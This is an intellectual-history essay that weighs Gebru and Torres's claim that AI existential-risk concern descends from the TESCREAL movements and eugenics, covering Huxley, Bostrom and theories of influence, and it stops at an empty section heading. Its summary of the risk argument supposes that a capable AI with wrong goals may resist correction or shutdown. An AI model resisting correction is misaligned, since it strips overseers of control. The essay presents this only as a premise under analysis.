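# Does AI existential risk concern descend from the "TESCREAL" ideologies? The Gebru–Torres genealogy as intellectual history

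## The acronym, the seven movements and the worry about AI

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The philosopher Émile P. Torres proposed it while writing a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Since 2023 the two have used it for what they regard as a single bundle of ideologies rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. They think this bundle lies behind both the race to build artificial general intelligence and much of the talk of AI wiping out humanity. Their account is a genealogy in the intellectual historian's sense, tracing where the ideas came from and who passed them to whom.

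Whether the story is true is a question for historians. It has found a wider audience because critics of the AI companies often cite the ancestry as a reason to discount the warning. Truthdig, the progressive news site that published much of Torres's writing on the subject, introduced one piece in June 2023 by advising that when people speak of existential risk from AI one should "always look under the hood". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, charges that the movement to build such AI uses the language of safety "to evade accountability". Whether the worry about AI descends from these movements is a separate question from whether it would be any less credible if it did, though the two are easy to confuse.

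### The worry and its premises

AI risk concern is the view that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparably irreversible catastrophe, and that this deserves serious effort now. It differs from concern about the harms AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, which are the subject of Gebru's own research. Most versions focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a web summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, collects several differing definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, defines it as a computer that matches the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated person in real time.

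Put plainly, the argument has four premises:

1. People may build AI systems that are far more capable than humans at most intellectual tasks.
2. The goals those systems end up with may not be the goals that their makers, or people in general, want them to have.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals may resist correction, since it will not achieve those goals if someone alters it or switches it off.
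4. If people cannot correct such a system, the result may be irreversible: extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

Every premise contains a "may", and each assumes the ones before it, so the probability of catastrophe by this path is a product of four conditional probabilities. Someone who gave every step even odds would arrive at about 6 per cent. People who accept the form of the argument can therefore reach very different estimates, and they do. Torres compares two of them in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the June 2023 Truthdig article that explained the acronym to a general readership. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who appears at several points in the genealogy, expects that if anyone builds AGI under something like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks the probability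 of doom is very low and calls the development of AI a moral obligation.

The four premises concern what may happen. To conclude that it "deserves serious effort now", one also needs a view of what would be lost. The lives of the eight billion people now alive are reason enough if the probability is large enough to compete with other dangers to them. Some people also count everyone who might otherwise be born later, and then even a minute probability may be enough. Gebru met this reasoning early. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 public conversation with Torres, she recalled someone who had attended an effective altruism conference more than ten years before. The person told her that however small the chance of a superintelligence wanting to extinguish us, stopping it mattered most, because there will be so many people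 in the future. She thought this was ridiculous.

### The seven movements

Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle. It is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind and, in its bolder forms, to become "posthuman". Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* mentions indefinitely long lives, new senses like echolocation and mathematical skill to rival John von Neumann's. The essay is critical of the acronym and appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. A University of Fribourg series on the seven movements describes transhumanism's aims more soberly as prolonging, improving and enhancing life through science, medicine and technology. The British biologist Julian Huxley set out the idea under this name in a 1957 essay, writing that the human species can, if it wishes, "transcend itself". An organised movement followed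 only in the late 1980s. Its best-known philosopher, Nick Bostrom, founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998.

Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, and it was libertarian. It took shape from 1988 around Max More and Tom Morrow, who founded the Extropy Institute. In his *Extropian Principles*, More defines extropy, roughly the opposite of entropy, as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropians expected extropy to grow without limit, and they trusted free markets rather than governments to make that happen. Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to their circle. The institute closed in 2006, and Torres describes Extropianism as mostly defunct.

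Singularitarians expect a moment, the Singularity, after which technological change outruns human understanding. In the version most relevant to AI, the cause is an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine good enough at designing machines improves itself repeatedly and soon far surpasses people. Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991. The movement's best-known text is Ray Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which gives 2045 as the date. Yudkowsky had already given the movement an institution in 2000, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

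The C in the acronym stands for modern Cosmism, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres counts the Cosmism of Russian thinkers in the later nineteenth century among the movement's roots. Goertzel foresees humans merging with technology, uploading their minds, spreading to the stars and eventually engineering spacetime. With Cassio Pennachin, he also edited the 2007 book that brought the term "AGI" into general use. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had suggested the term.

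Rationalism, capitalized, means the community around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and that aims at "improving human reasoning and decision-making", chiefly through probability theory and the study of cognitive bias. It is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz. The community's central text is a long series of Yudkowsky's blog essays that members call the Sequences. AI was a main preoccupation from early on, and the site's team describe themselves as mostly motivated by trying to make the outcomes of powerful AI good.

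Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and explicit calculation to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. It became organised in 2011, when the Centre for Effective Altruism formed in Oxford around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) is the usual introduction. The movement focused first on global poverty, and some members took highly paid jobs to give more away ("earning to give"). Its career-advice arm, 80,000 Hours, has since put AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its list of recommended careers.

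Longtermism grew out of effective altruism. It holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and in its strong form the overriding one. The word dates from 2017, and Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong form in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2019), but the reasoning goes back at least to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003). That reasoning is largely arithmetic. If humanity survives and settles space, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. Torres compares Bostrom's figure of at least 10<sup>58</sup> possible digital people with the 1.3 billion people who live in multidimensional poverty now. Because so many future lives are at stake, longtermists give great weight to "existential risk", Bostrom's term for anything that would end humanity or permanently destroy its potential.

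### Eugenics in two waves

Francis Galton, the English scientist, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by influencing who has children. He had already argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit their abilities and that judicious marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. Positive eugenics encourages the supposedly fit to have more children, while negative eugenics prevents the supposedly unfit from having any. California practised negative eugenics by forcibly sterilising people from 1909 until 1979.

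Gebru and Torres call all of this the first wave. Torres explained in the Truthdig conversation that its distinguishing feature is its method, in which a programme works on the reproductive patterns of a whole population so that the frequency of a trait such as intelligence shifts over many generations. Gebru and Torres use "second-wave eugenics" to mean enhancement by technology. Torres traces it to the genetic engineering of the 1970s and the hopes for nanotechnology in the 1980s, and says it merged with transhumanism around 1990. This kind of enhancement doesn't take generations, and its advocates present it as an individual choice, which is why philosophers also speak of "liberal eugenics". Torres doubts that such a programme would stay liberal in practice. In this usage, "eugenics" covers both forced sterilisation by a state and an adult's wish for a better memory.

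### Gebru, Torres and the spread of the term

Timnit Gebru works on algorithmic bias and data mining. She co-founded the group Black in AI and was a researcher at Google, where she co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models. By her account, Google fired her for such concerns; the company described her departure as a resignation. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The eugenic strand she saw in the AGI movement drew her to the joint paper. She said she had not known what cosmism was until she and Torres read Goertzel's 2007 book, and that she was surprised to find the link so direct.

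For about the first decade of their career, Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", identified as a transhumanist, a longtermist and an effective altruist. They wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, and in 2017 published an introduction to the field, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*. They remember discussing with others in that community how to get prominent AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to take superintelligence seriously.

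Torres gave Gebru three reasons for leaving longtermism. They had begun to read scholars who were not white men, and the techno-utopian vision looked impoverished by comparison. They had studied population ethics, which deals with the value of creating people, and found the arguments for longtermism weaker than they had hoped. And they had read about utopian movements that turned violent, many of which had combined a vision of paradise with broadly utilitarian reasoning about means. Torres did not immediately drop the subject of AI and extinction after leaving. In August 2022, when they were already a public critic of longtermism, they wrote an opinion article for *The Washington Post* on how AI could accidentally wipe out humanity.

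Torres coined the acronym because listing each person's affiliations had made the draft of the paper unmanageable. Describing Bostrom, for example, meant mentioning that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the Singularity, knew Goertzel well, had close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism. Torres arranged the initials roughly in the order the movements appeared. Gebru was soon using the acronym on social media, and in the spring of 2023 it appeared in the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *The Washington Spectator*, a year before the paper came out. Andreessen for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList".

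Torres's own account of the acronym appeared on 15 June 2023 in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, a Truthdig series that Torres curated. The series had opened that January with a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996. Bostrom apologised for the email, but Torres maintains that he did not apologise for its claim about race and intelligence. The June article first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Its examples are Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried. Later that year Gebru asked whether the acronym would have to expand to include effective accelerationism, a new movement for building AI as fast as possible.

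The paper, "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", came out in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Within months, Brennan published a reply in *Asterisk* disputing that the seven movements belong together. Anuja Jaiswal summarised the paper for readers of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025).

By the autumn of 2026 the term had spread well beyond its first readers. In September Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, urged readers of *Tech Policy Press* to confront the bundle, which she connects with a wider politics she calls technofascism. She admitted that some of her peers in civil society find the acronym off-putting and offered substitutes, including Adam Becker's "the ideology of technological salvation" and Douglas Rushkoff's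 "The Mindset". A month later the term had reached the Catholic right, where Eric Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, told readers of *Crisis Magazine* that it amounts to a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism", though he granted that most of the people critics label this way reject the term.

On 5 November Gil Duran (2026) published *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, an interview with Gebru for his podcast *The Nerd Reich*, which had earlier devoted an episode to Torres and TESCREAL. Gebru recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. She said he answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. She interprets such talk as a coded claim that AI will bring utopia if the speakers control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

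## What Gebru and Torres claim, and what would show descent

Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper is motivated by a puzzle about engineering. Many organisations say that they are building AGI and that it will be safe. But to test whether a system is safe, an engineer has to know what people will use it for, and AGI by design has no particular use. In a passage that Jaiswal quotes, Gebru and Torres conclude that "one cannot design appropriate tests" for such a system. If they are right, it is odd that so many capable people want to build one. They ask which ideologies are at work, rather than putting this down to misguided optimism. Their evidence comes from writings by leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on its projects and money, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism.

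### The argument as six claims

Their answer can be laid out as six claims:

1. The seven movements go back, through transhumanism, to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.
2. The movements share people, institutions and funders.
3. They share a picture of the future, in which technology brings either paradise or doom, and a preoccupation with intelligence, often in the form of IQ.
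4. These ideas drive the race to build AGI, even though not everyone in the race holds them.
5. Talk of safety and of existential danger helps the builders evade accountability for harm they already do.
6. Researchers should give up trying to build a system for everything and build well-defined systems that they can test.

Gebru and Torres make a strong claim about eugenics, writing that the movements "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics". Both called the connection "direct" in their Truthdig conversation, but they seem to have meant different things. Torres meant the ancestry of transhumanism. In Torres's account, eugenicists who hoped to breed the best possible human beings asked why they should stop there, and so arrived at the idea of a superior posthuman species. Gebru meant Goertzel, who in her reading wants AGI because he wants posthumans "that are not even human".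 Goertzel's hopes are good evidence about his own motives, but they connect AGI with eugenics only if Torres's account of transhumanism is also right.

The claim about shared people and money has the most concrete support. Torres said that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. Gebru said members of the movements "all go to the same conferences", and gave this as a reason for using one acronym. According to Jaiswal, the paper's list of wealthy adherents or sympathisers includes Musk, Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Gebru and Torres say the people on the list have contributed tens of billions of dollars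 to the bundle.

Gebru and Torres call the shared picture of the future an eschatology, the theological term for the doctrine of last things. In the June 2023 Truthdig article, Torres compared cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, to resurrection, a benevolent AGI to God, and a hostile one to a demon. Gebru and Torres also argue that the "obsession with IQ" began with the first-wave eugenicists, and they point to support within the movements for Charles Murray, the American political scientist notorious for his claims about race and IQ. Torres cites a former effective altruist who reported in *Vox* that leaders of the movement had tried out a scheme for scoring members. It deducted points for an IQ below 120 and for work on global poverty or climate change, and added points for work on AGI safety. The trial shows what some leaders were willing to consider, but not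 how many members would have approved.

The texts differ on how strongly the ideas drive the race to build AGI. In the June 2023 article, Torres called them "a central reason" why OpenAI and DeepMind are trying to build it, while granting that Microsoft and Google want profits. The paper's abstract, which DAIR reproduces in part, refers to a framework that "motivates much of this goal". In the later reference entry, Torres wrote that the race "emerged out of" the movement and that the acronym gets at its "root causes". A reader could accept that transhumanist hopes are one motive among several and still doubt that the race needed them to start.

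Gebru and Torres also allow that people who work on AGI may not notice how close they are to these ideologies. This is reasonable, since an organisation can pursue its founders' aims long after most of its staff have stopped thinking about them. But it makes the claim harder to test, because an engineer's sincere denial counts for little and the evidence has to come from founders, funders and mission statements. Definitions of AGI also differ so much that it is unclear what the ideas are supposed to motivate. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, argues that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. If one company means a machine that does most paid work and another means a godlike successor to humanity, the bundle may explain the second ambition much better than the first.

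The charge is that companies evade accountability in two ways. By describing their systems as like human beings, they draw attention away from the people they exploit or deceive. By describing AGI as a danger to the species, they can present themselves as safety organisations while releasing unsafe products. In the conversation, Gebru said that OpenAI had asked the US Congress for regulation and then, when Europe regulated, warned that it might have to leave the European Union. She also mentioned the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of the work. She recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, asked on CNN about her concerns over language models, had treated them as minuscule compared with his own. The charge concerns how companies and prominent people use a worry. They can exploit a sound worry as easily as an unsound one, so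 the charge could be true wherever the worry came from.

Much the same is true of the closing recommendation to build well-defined systems. It rests on the point about testing, and would be just as strong if Julian Huxley had had no influence on AI researchers. Gebru and Torres judge AGI unsafe on other grounds, and use the genealogy to explain why people pursue it.

### Why one bundle

Gebru and Torres list four properties the seven movements share: their history and present-day communities, their eschatology, their discriminatory attitudes, and their influence in the technology industry. In the June 2023 article, Torres gives four reasons for bundling them: each new ideology arose from earlier ones, which shaped it; the same individuals and overlapping communities carried several of them at once; eugenic tendencies have "rippled through" nearly all of them; and many members see themselves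 as literally saving the world. Torres adds that the bundle's enormous influence is perhaps its most important feature. Influence makes the bundle worth caring about, but it does not show that the bundle is one thing.

Two of these reasons concern history and two concern likeness, and Torres's comparison for the whole bundle mixes them. Torres writes that the movements resemble suburban sprawl, "a cluster of municipalities without any clear borders between them". But towns that now run together usually began separately and grew into one another. If Rationalism and effective altruism met in that way, their present closeness would not show that one came from the other, still less that both came from eugenics. Torres does believe that they descended from earlier members of the bundle, as the phrase about each new ideology arising from previous ones shows, but the comparison to sprawl doesn't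 support that belief.

### From building AGI to fearing it

Gebru and Torres's central claim is about why people are trying to build AGI. Globaia notes this in its summary, and Brennan, a critic, also starts from the claim that the acronym helps explain the race to build AI. Gebru and Torres also discuss the fear of extinction, both as the reverse of the hope for utopia ("two sides of the same coin") and as a cover for companies. The claim that AI risk concern itself descends from the bundle goes further than this.

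Torres makes the claim of descent outright in the June 2023 article: the ideologies "explain the recent emergence" of AI doomerism, longtermists "pioneered the field" of AI safety, and longtermism is "a major reason" for the alarm about AGI. According to the line above the article, AI boosters and doomers have "common origins". A popular version had already gone further. An article on the website People of Color in Tech reported that prominent technology figures were voicing concern about superintelligent AI and the future of humanity, then said that "these ideologies have deeply racist foundations". The first sentence mentions no ideology, so a reader can only suppose that the concern is one. The blogger Ben Werdmuller (2023) quoted these lines in a post with the article's title, *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists*. Stephen Downes, in a post with the same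 title, introduced them with the words "Here's the argument", though his longer extract also names the seven movements. Anyone who read only the first two sentences would have thought the argument was about the fear of AI, when Gebru and Torres had mostly been writing about the ambition to build it.

In Torres's version, "descends from the bundle" could refer to the people who first organised around the worry, its sudden prominence in 2023, or the argument itself. Torres makes a claim about the organisers when crediting longtermists with pioneering AI safety, and about prominence when explaining the emergence of doomerism. Neither claim explains where anyone got the idea that a capable system may have the wrong goals and resist correction.

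Torres suggests that the idea might have arisen as the AGI "finish line got closer", when some people in the movements began to fear that their plan would backfire and destroy humanity together with the promised utopia. The fear would then have grown out of the hope for utopia, but the timing fits poorly. Torres told Gebru that Yudkowsky grew anxious about the Singularity in the early 2000s, some two decades before anyone could have thought the finish line near. Nor does the promised utopia give any reason to think that machines will be hard to correct, though it does affect how much there is to lose.

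The quarrel between doomers and accelerationists raises a related problem. Torres describes the two as schools within a single movement that picture the same future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. In a line that DAIR quotes, Torres calls the visions of effective altruism and effective accelerationism "more or less identical". If so, the shared vision might explain why Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think AGI is momentous, but it cannot explain why Yudkowsky expects extinction and Andreessen dismisses it. Their disagreement must have another source, perhaps their arguments about whether such systems can be controlled. For descent to matter, the genealogy most needs to explain the origin of that part of AI risk concern.

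In Gebru's history of the companies, the worry is a cause of the race, which doesn't fit easily with a simple story in which ideology came first and alarm followed. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI, she said in the conversation, with money from Musk and Thiel. Google's purchase of the company alarmed Musk and others, who started OpenAI. Some people then found OpenAI insufficiently committed to effective altruism and left to found Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of dollars, largely from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. On this account, fear of AGI in the wrong hands helped to create two of the leading firms building it. If Gebru is right, this is an important effect of the worry, but it leaves open where the worry came from.

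She also raised the hardest cases for the risk claim herself. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, she said, had not been in the bundle. Bengio had not worried about existential risk until he spoke to Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and "all of a sudden, he's in full-blown Doomer mode". She thinks Hinton's connection was his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In each case she has proposed a route that can be checked. Still, the conversation with Tegmark may have given Bengio a new idea, or led him to take seriously one he already knew. Torres remembers how hard it was to interest either scientist in superintelligence, which suggests that both may have heard the argument long before they accepted it.

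### Five relations, one of them descent

A later idea descends from an earlier one if someone took it from there. In a genealogy on this scale, at least four other relations are easy to mistake for descent, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The name that Goertzel's Cosmism shares with Russian Cosmism would not by itself connect them. People can keep a word after its meaning changes, as physicists kept "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", for something they later learned to split. A shared name may be a clue that someone read an earlier writer, but showing a connection still requires evidence that they did.

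The link between two movements may be a person who belonged to both. Isaac Newton worked for years on both alchemy and mechanics, and historians have argued at length over whether his alchemy helped him to accept that bodies could attract each other at a distance. The fact that he did both does not settle the question. Similarly, a person who belongs to two movements has the opportunity to carry an idea from one to the other, but showing that they did so requires looking at what they then wrote. The overlapping memberships in the genealogy are therefore a good reason to look for descent, but they do not establish it.

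Funders are a step further removed from intellectual descent, since a donor need not contribute any ideas. Tallinn put money both into a company that was building AGI and into institutes that study how humanity might end. Andreessen, who is on Gebru and Torres's list of wealthy supporters, thinks the danger is negligible. Donors can choose which ideas to support, and their money can turn an obscure idea into a profession with salaries and conferences. That helps explain why the idea is prominent, but not how anyone first thought of it.

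Descent means that someone took an idea from an earlier source, such as a text, lecture, letter or mailing list. The evidence for it is citations, borrowed definitions, and arguments that follow the same steps in the same order. Torres pointed out an example to Gebru. Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined the term by reference to transhumanism, and about a year later he widened the definition to include utilitarian considerations.

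Finally, movements can resemble each other without any transmission between them. When Torres described effective altruists as people who want to do the most good possible, Gebru replied that twentieth-century eugenicists wanted that too. She immediately added that nobody announces a wish to be as evil as possible, which weakens the comparison. A trait that nearly every reform movement has cannot show that one of them came from another. Resemblance is better evidence of descent when the shared feature is unusual, which is why people who suspect plagiarism look for shared mistakes.

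### Skinner on influence

Historians of political thought have long worried about loose claims of influence. In "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969), the Cambridge historian Quentin Skinner mocked a chain of influence that scholars had assembled for Edmund Burke. Burke was supposedly answering Bolingbroke, who was influenced by Locke, who was either following or resisting Hobbes, who was influenced by Machiavelli. Each step looked plausible to someone, but the chain ended up tying all these thinkers to Machiavelli.

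Skinner proposed that historians should explain a doctrine by an earlier writer's influence only if they know that the later writer had studied the earlier one, could not have found the doctrine in anyone else, and could not have reached it independently. He thought the chain of influence from Machiavelli through Hobbes to Locke failed the first condition, because Hobbes never openly discusses Machiavelli and Locke never openly discusses Hobbes.

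Taken literally, the conditions are too strict. Almost any worthwhile doctrine appears in more than one book, and no historian can prove that a clever person could not have thought of an idea alone. If a writer tells us where an idea came from, it also hardly matters that it was available elsewhere. It seems better to treat the conditions as a list of rival explanations. A documented connection is strong evidence of influence when there are few rivals, but much weaker evidence when the idea was widespread or obvious.

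This matters for Gebru and Torres's claim about prejudice. In the abstract that DAIR reproduces, they say that the framework behind AGI has its roots in eugenics and that "as a result" many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build it. The attitudes may well be widespread, but the causal claim needs further argument, because racism and sexism had plenty of other ways to reach California software companies in the 1990s.

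### A pedigree and a genealogy

The philosopher Raymond Geuss sets out the technical history of the word "genealogy" in "Nietzsche and Genealogy" (1994). He begins by contrasting Nietzsche's genealogies with the older pedigree. His example is Agamemnon's sceptre in the *Iliad*, which Hephaestus made for Zeus and which passed by way of Hermes and Pelops down to Agamemnon. A pedigree of this kind has a single origin, an unbroken line of succession, and a value that each step preserves. The sceptre gives Agamemnon authority because it first belonged to Zeus.

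Unlike a pedigree, a genealogy in Nietzsche's sense traces something like Christian morality or punishment back to a number of separate practices that had little to do with each other until someone combined them. People also take over old practices for new purposes, so the origin of punishment tells us very little about what it is for now. A history like this can unsettle people who believed they had a pedigree, but it doesn't condemn a practice by finding a villain at its origin.

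Gebru and Torres's account is a pedigree in which the ancestry counts against the descendant. It traces a line from one main origin through transhumanism and finds the same discriminatory attitudes at the far end. Torres moves slightly closer to Nietzsche's kind of genealogy by adding Russian Cosmism to the roots, since a movement with two unrelated ancestors no longer owes its character to either alone. The historical question is whether the line is unbroken and what passed along it. Whether a bad ancestor would discredit an argument is a separate question.

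### Three questions for every link

Skinner's conditions and Geuss's contrast can be turned into three questions to put to each link in the genealogy:

1. Is there a documented path, such as a text that the later person read, a meeting, or an acknowledgement?
2. Is there another source from which the idea could have come, including the person's own reasoning?
3. Did the content of the argument for AI risk travel along the path, or did something else, such as a name, a hope or a grant?

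Darwin's debt to Thomas Malthus shows how they work. Malthus argued in 1798 that unchecked population grows by multiplication while the food supply grows only by addition, so hunger and misery constantly hold numbers down. The path to Darwin is very well documented. He read Malthus in September 1838, made notes at the time, and wrote in his autobiography that the book had given him a theory to work with. The link fails the strict form of Skinner's test, because Darwin already knew from the botanist Augustin de Candolle and the geologist Charles Lyell that species compete for room. Historians still accept it, because Darwin himself described what Malthus had added. Darwin took the arithmetic from Malthus, but his theory does not need Malthus's politics. Malthus had written to refute William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who believed that society could be made perfect, and he opposed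 the English system of poor relief.

Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, described something very like natural selection in 1831, in an appendix to a book about timber for warships. His account is much closer to Darwin's theory than anything in Malthus. When Matthew complained in 1860, Darwin agreed that Matthew had anticipated him but said he had never heard of the book. Most historians treat this as a case of independent discovery because there is no known path from Matthew to Darwin. Alfred Russel Wallace also arrived at natural selection separately from Darwin, but both men had read Malthus, so they shared a source.

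The question about content is the one most likely to make a difference in the case of AI, as an example from the eugenic part of the genealogy shows. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will outbreed the more gifted, until humanity evolves into a species he calls *homo philoprogenitus*, "lover of many offspring". The passage appears in Torres's Truthdig article, and it is hard to read as anything other than a eugenicist's worry. Takeover by a superintelligence is on the same list, but neither item supports the other, so one could delete the item about fertility without affecting the one about superintelligence. Torres is therefore right that eugenic content got into the study of existential risk, but the argument about AI could still have come from somewhere else.

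A chain of influences does not by itself establish descent, either. Malthus influenced Darwin, and *On the Origin of Species* influenced Darwin's cousin Francis Galton, who said it had marked an epoch in his mental development. Both influences are documented. But Darwin took a point about population growth from Malthus, and Galton took a point about inherited differences from Darwin, so the two links don't show that eugenics descends from Malthus. Galton had also read Malthus directly. In *Hereditary Genius* he called Malthus's advice to marry late pernicious, because prudent people would follow it and leave the next generation to the imprudent.

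## From eugenics to transhumanism

Gebru and Torres's line from eugenics to AI passes through one man, Julian Huxley (1887–1975), the first director-general of UNESCO. He championed eugenics for half a century and gave the English word "transhumanism" roughly its present meaning. In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, the historian Ingrid Dunér (2025) uses his private papers to trace his ideas from the 1910s to the Californian futurists of the 1990s. Her book shows that the link has two parts, one from the eugenicists to Huxley and one from Huxley to the Extropians. The evidence is much stronger for one part than for the other.

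### Huxley and his circle

Huxley's biological experiments made headlines after the First World War, and he used the attention to recommend scientific control of the human population. In the 1920s he wanted the state to segregate or sterilise people whom doctors then called feeble-minded, and he urged Britain to copy Sweden's new institute for racial biology. He was vice-president of the Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944 and its president from 1959 to 1962. Dunér finds that all his life Huxley wanted society to discourage people he considered genetically defective from having children.

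She also argues that he cared less about the rank of any class or nation than about the whole species over evolutionary time. In *We Europeans* (1935), written with the anthropologist A. C. Haddon, he attacked the racial science that the Nazis were using, though in the previous decade he had written about Black Americans with crude prejudice.

Support for eugenics was common among the scientists Huxley knew, on the left as well as the right. *Daedalus* (1924), by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, includes an essay by an imaginary student 150 years in the future on how people learned to grow babies outside the womb. The student writes that only a small and superior minority now become parents, and that without this change civilisation would have collapsed, because its less desirable members were having more children than the rest. Haldane later became a sharp critic of compulsory sterilisation.

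J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer, was bolder in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He imagined people who lived in hollow globes in space, replaced their bodies with machinery and eventually joined their brains together. He thought eugenics could at best bring out what the species already had, and he wanted to alter the species itself. Torres's story of eugenicists who asked why they should stop at the best possible human being fits Bernal better than anyone else of his generation. But Bernal proposed to go further through surgery and engineering, not selective breeding.

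The American geneticist H. J. Muller, who won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, proposed in *Out of the Night* (1935) that women might choose to conceive with the sperm of outstanding men. The next year he wrote to Stalin to recommend the scheme. In 1939 he, Huxley and Haldane signed a manifesto arguing that no one could compare people's genetic worth until society gave them roughly equal conditions of life.

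Huxley, Muller and Haldane all attended a 1962 London symposium called "Man and His Future". Muller spoke there about voluntary "germinal choice", and Haldane speculated about astronauts with grasping feet, arguing that gibbons are better suited than humans to low gravity. The University of Fribourg series cites the meeting as evidence that transhumanism is "just eugenics in a new guise". The meeting does show that eugenicists of Huxley's generation were thinking about redesigning the species, but Huxley's own transhumanism predates it, because he had given it that name in 1951.

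### Dating the word

Huxley first used the word "transhumanism" in a 1951 lecture, as Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak pointed out in a 2015 note on its history. Torres has traced transhumanism to Huxley's *Religion without Revelation* (1927), and Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) mistakenly dates the word to the same book. Dard and Moatti, in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), also give the 1951 date. They attribute the mistake to a revised edition of the book, published in 1957, which they say includes the lecture. Dunér instead places the word in *New Bottles for New Wine*, a collection of Huxley's essays also published in 1957, and suspects that people confused the two books.

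Huxley coined "transhumanism" on 11 February 1951, in a private note about T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*, in which a character speaks of the suffering by which a human being is "transhumanised". "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" he wrote. He used the word in public that April, in Washington.

Other people had used the word before Huxley. The French engineer Jean Coutrot spoke in 1939 of a *transhumanisme* that would bring together different types of people and different kinds of humanism. He was a friend of Julian's brother, the novelist Aldous, but Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone can now establish whether the word passed between them. The Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall used the English form in 1940, in connection with Saint Paul. Harrison and Wolyniak think Huxley probably read Lighthall, though Dunér found no correspondence between the two men. Neither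 Coutrot nor Lighthall used the word to mean selective breeding.

According to Globaia's summary of Gebru and Torres, Huxley developed transhumanism while he was president of the Eugenics Society. His term began in 1959, after both the lecture and the essay "Transhumanism". This correction does little to distance him from eugenics, since he had been a eugenicist for more than thirty years by then. The year 1927 is a reasonable date for the ideas, though not for the word. Dunér shows that Huxley had worked on the same vision since the 1910s, under names such as "scientific humanism" and "evolutionary humanism", and in the 1927 book he already wrote that control over human nature was coming.

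In his essay *Transhumanism*, which *Ethics in Progress* reprinted in 2015, Huxley compares humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of evolution. He mostly wants humanity to explore human nature and improve education and surroundings. But he also wants "the quality of people, not mere quantity", a contrast eugenicists had drawn for decades, and he concludes that the world needs a policy on population growth. The connection to eugenics is plainer in his 1936 lecture to the Eugenics Society, where he said that eugenics would become part of "the religion of the future", the phrase he used for transhumanism in his 1951 note.

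Huxley was both a eugenicist and a transhumanist, and he regarded the two as parts of the same project. He had argued for conscious control of human evolution all along, so his transhumanism needs no other source. Gebru and Torres are right about this part of the link.

### From Huxley to the Extropians

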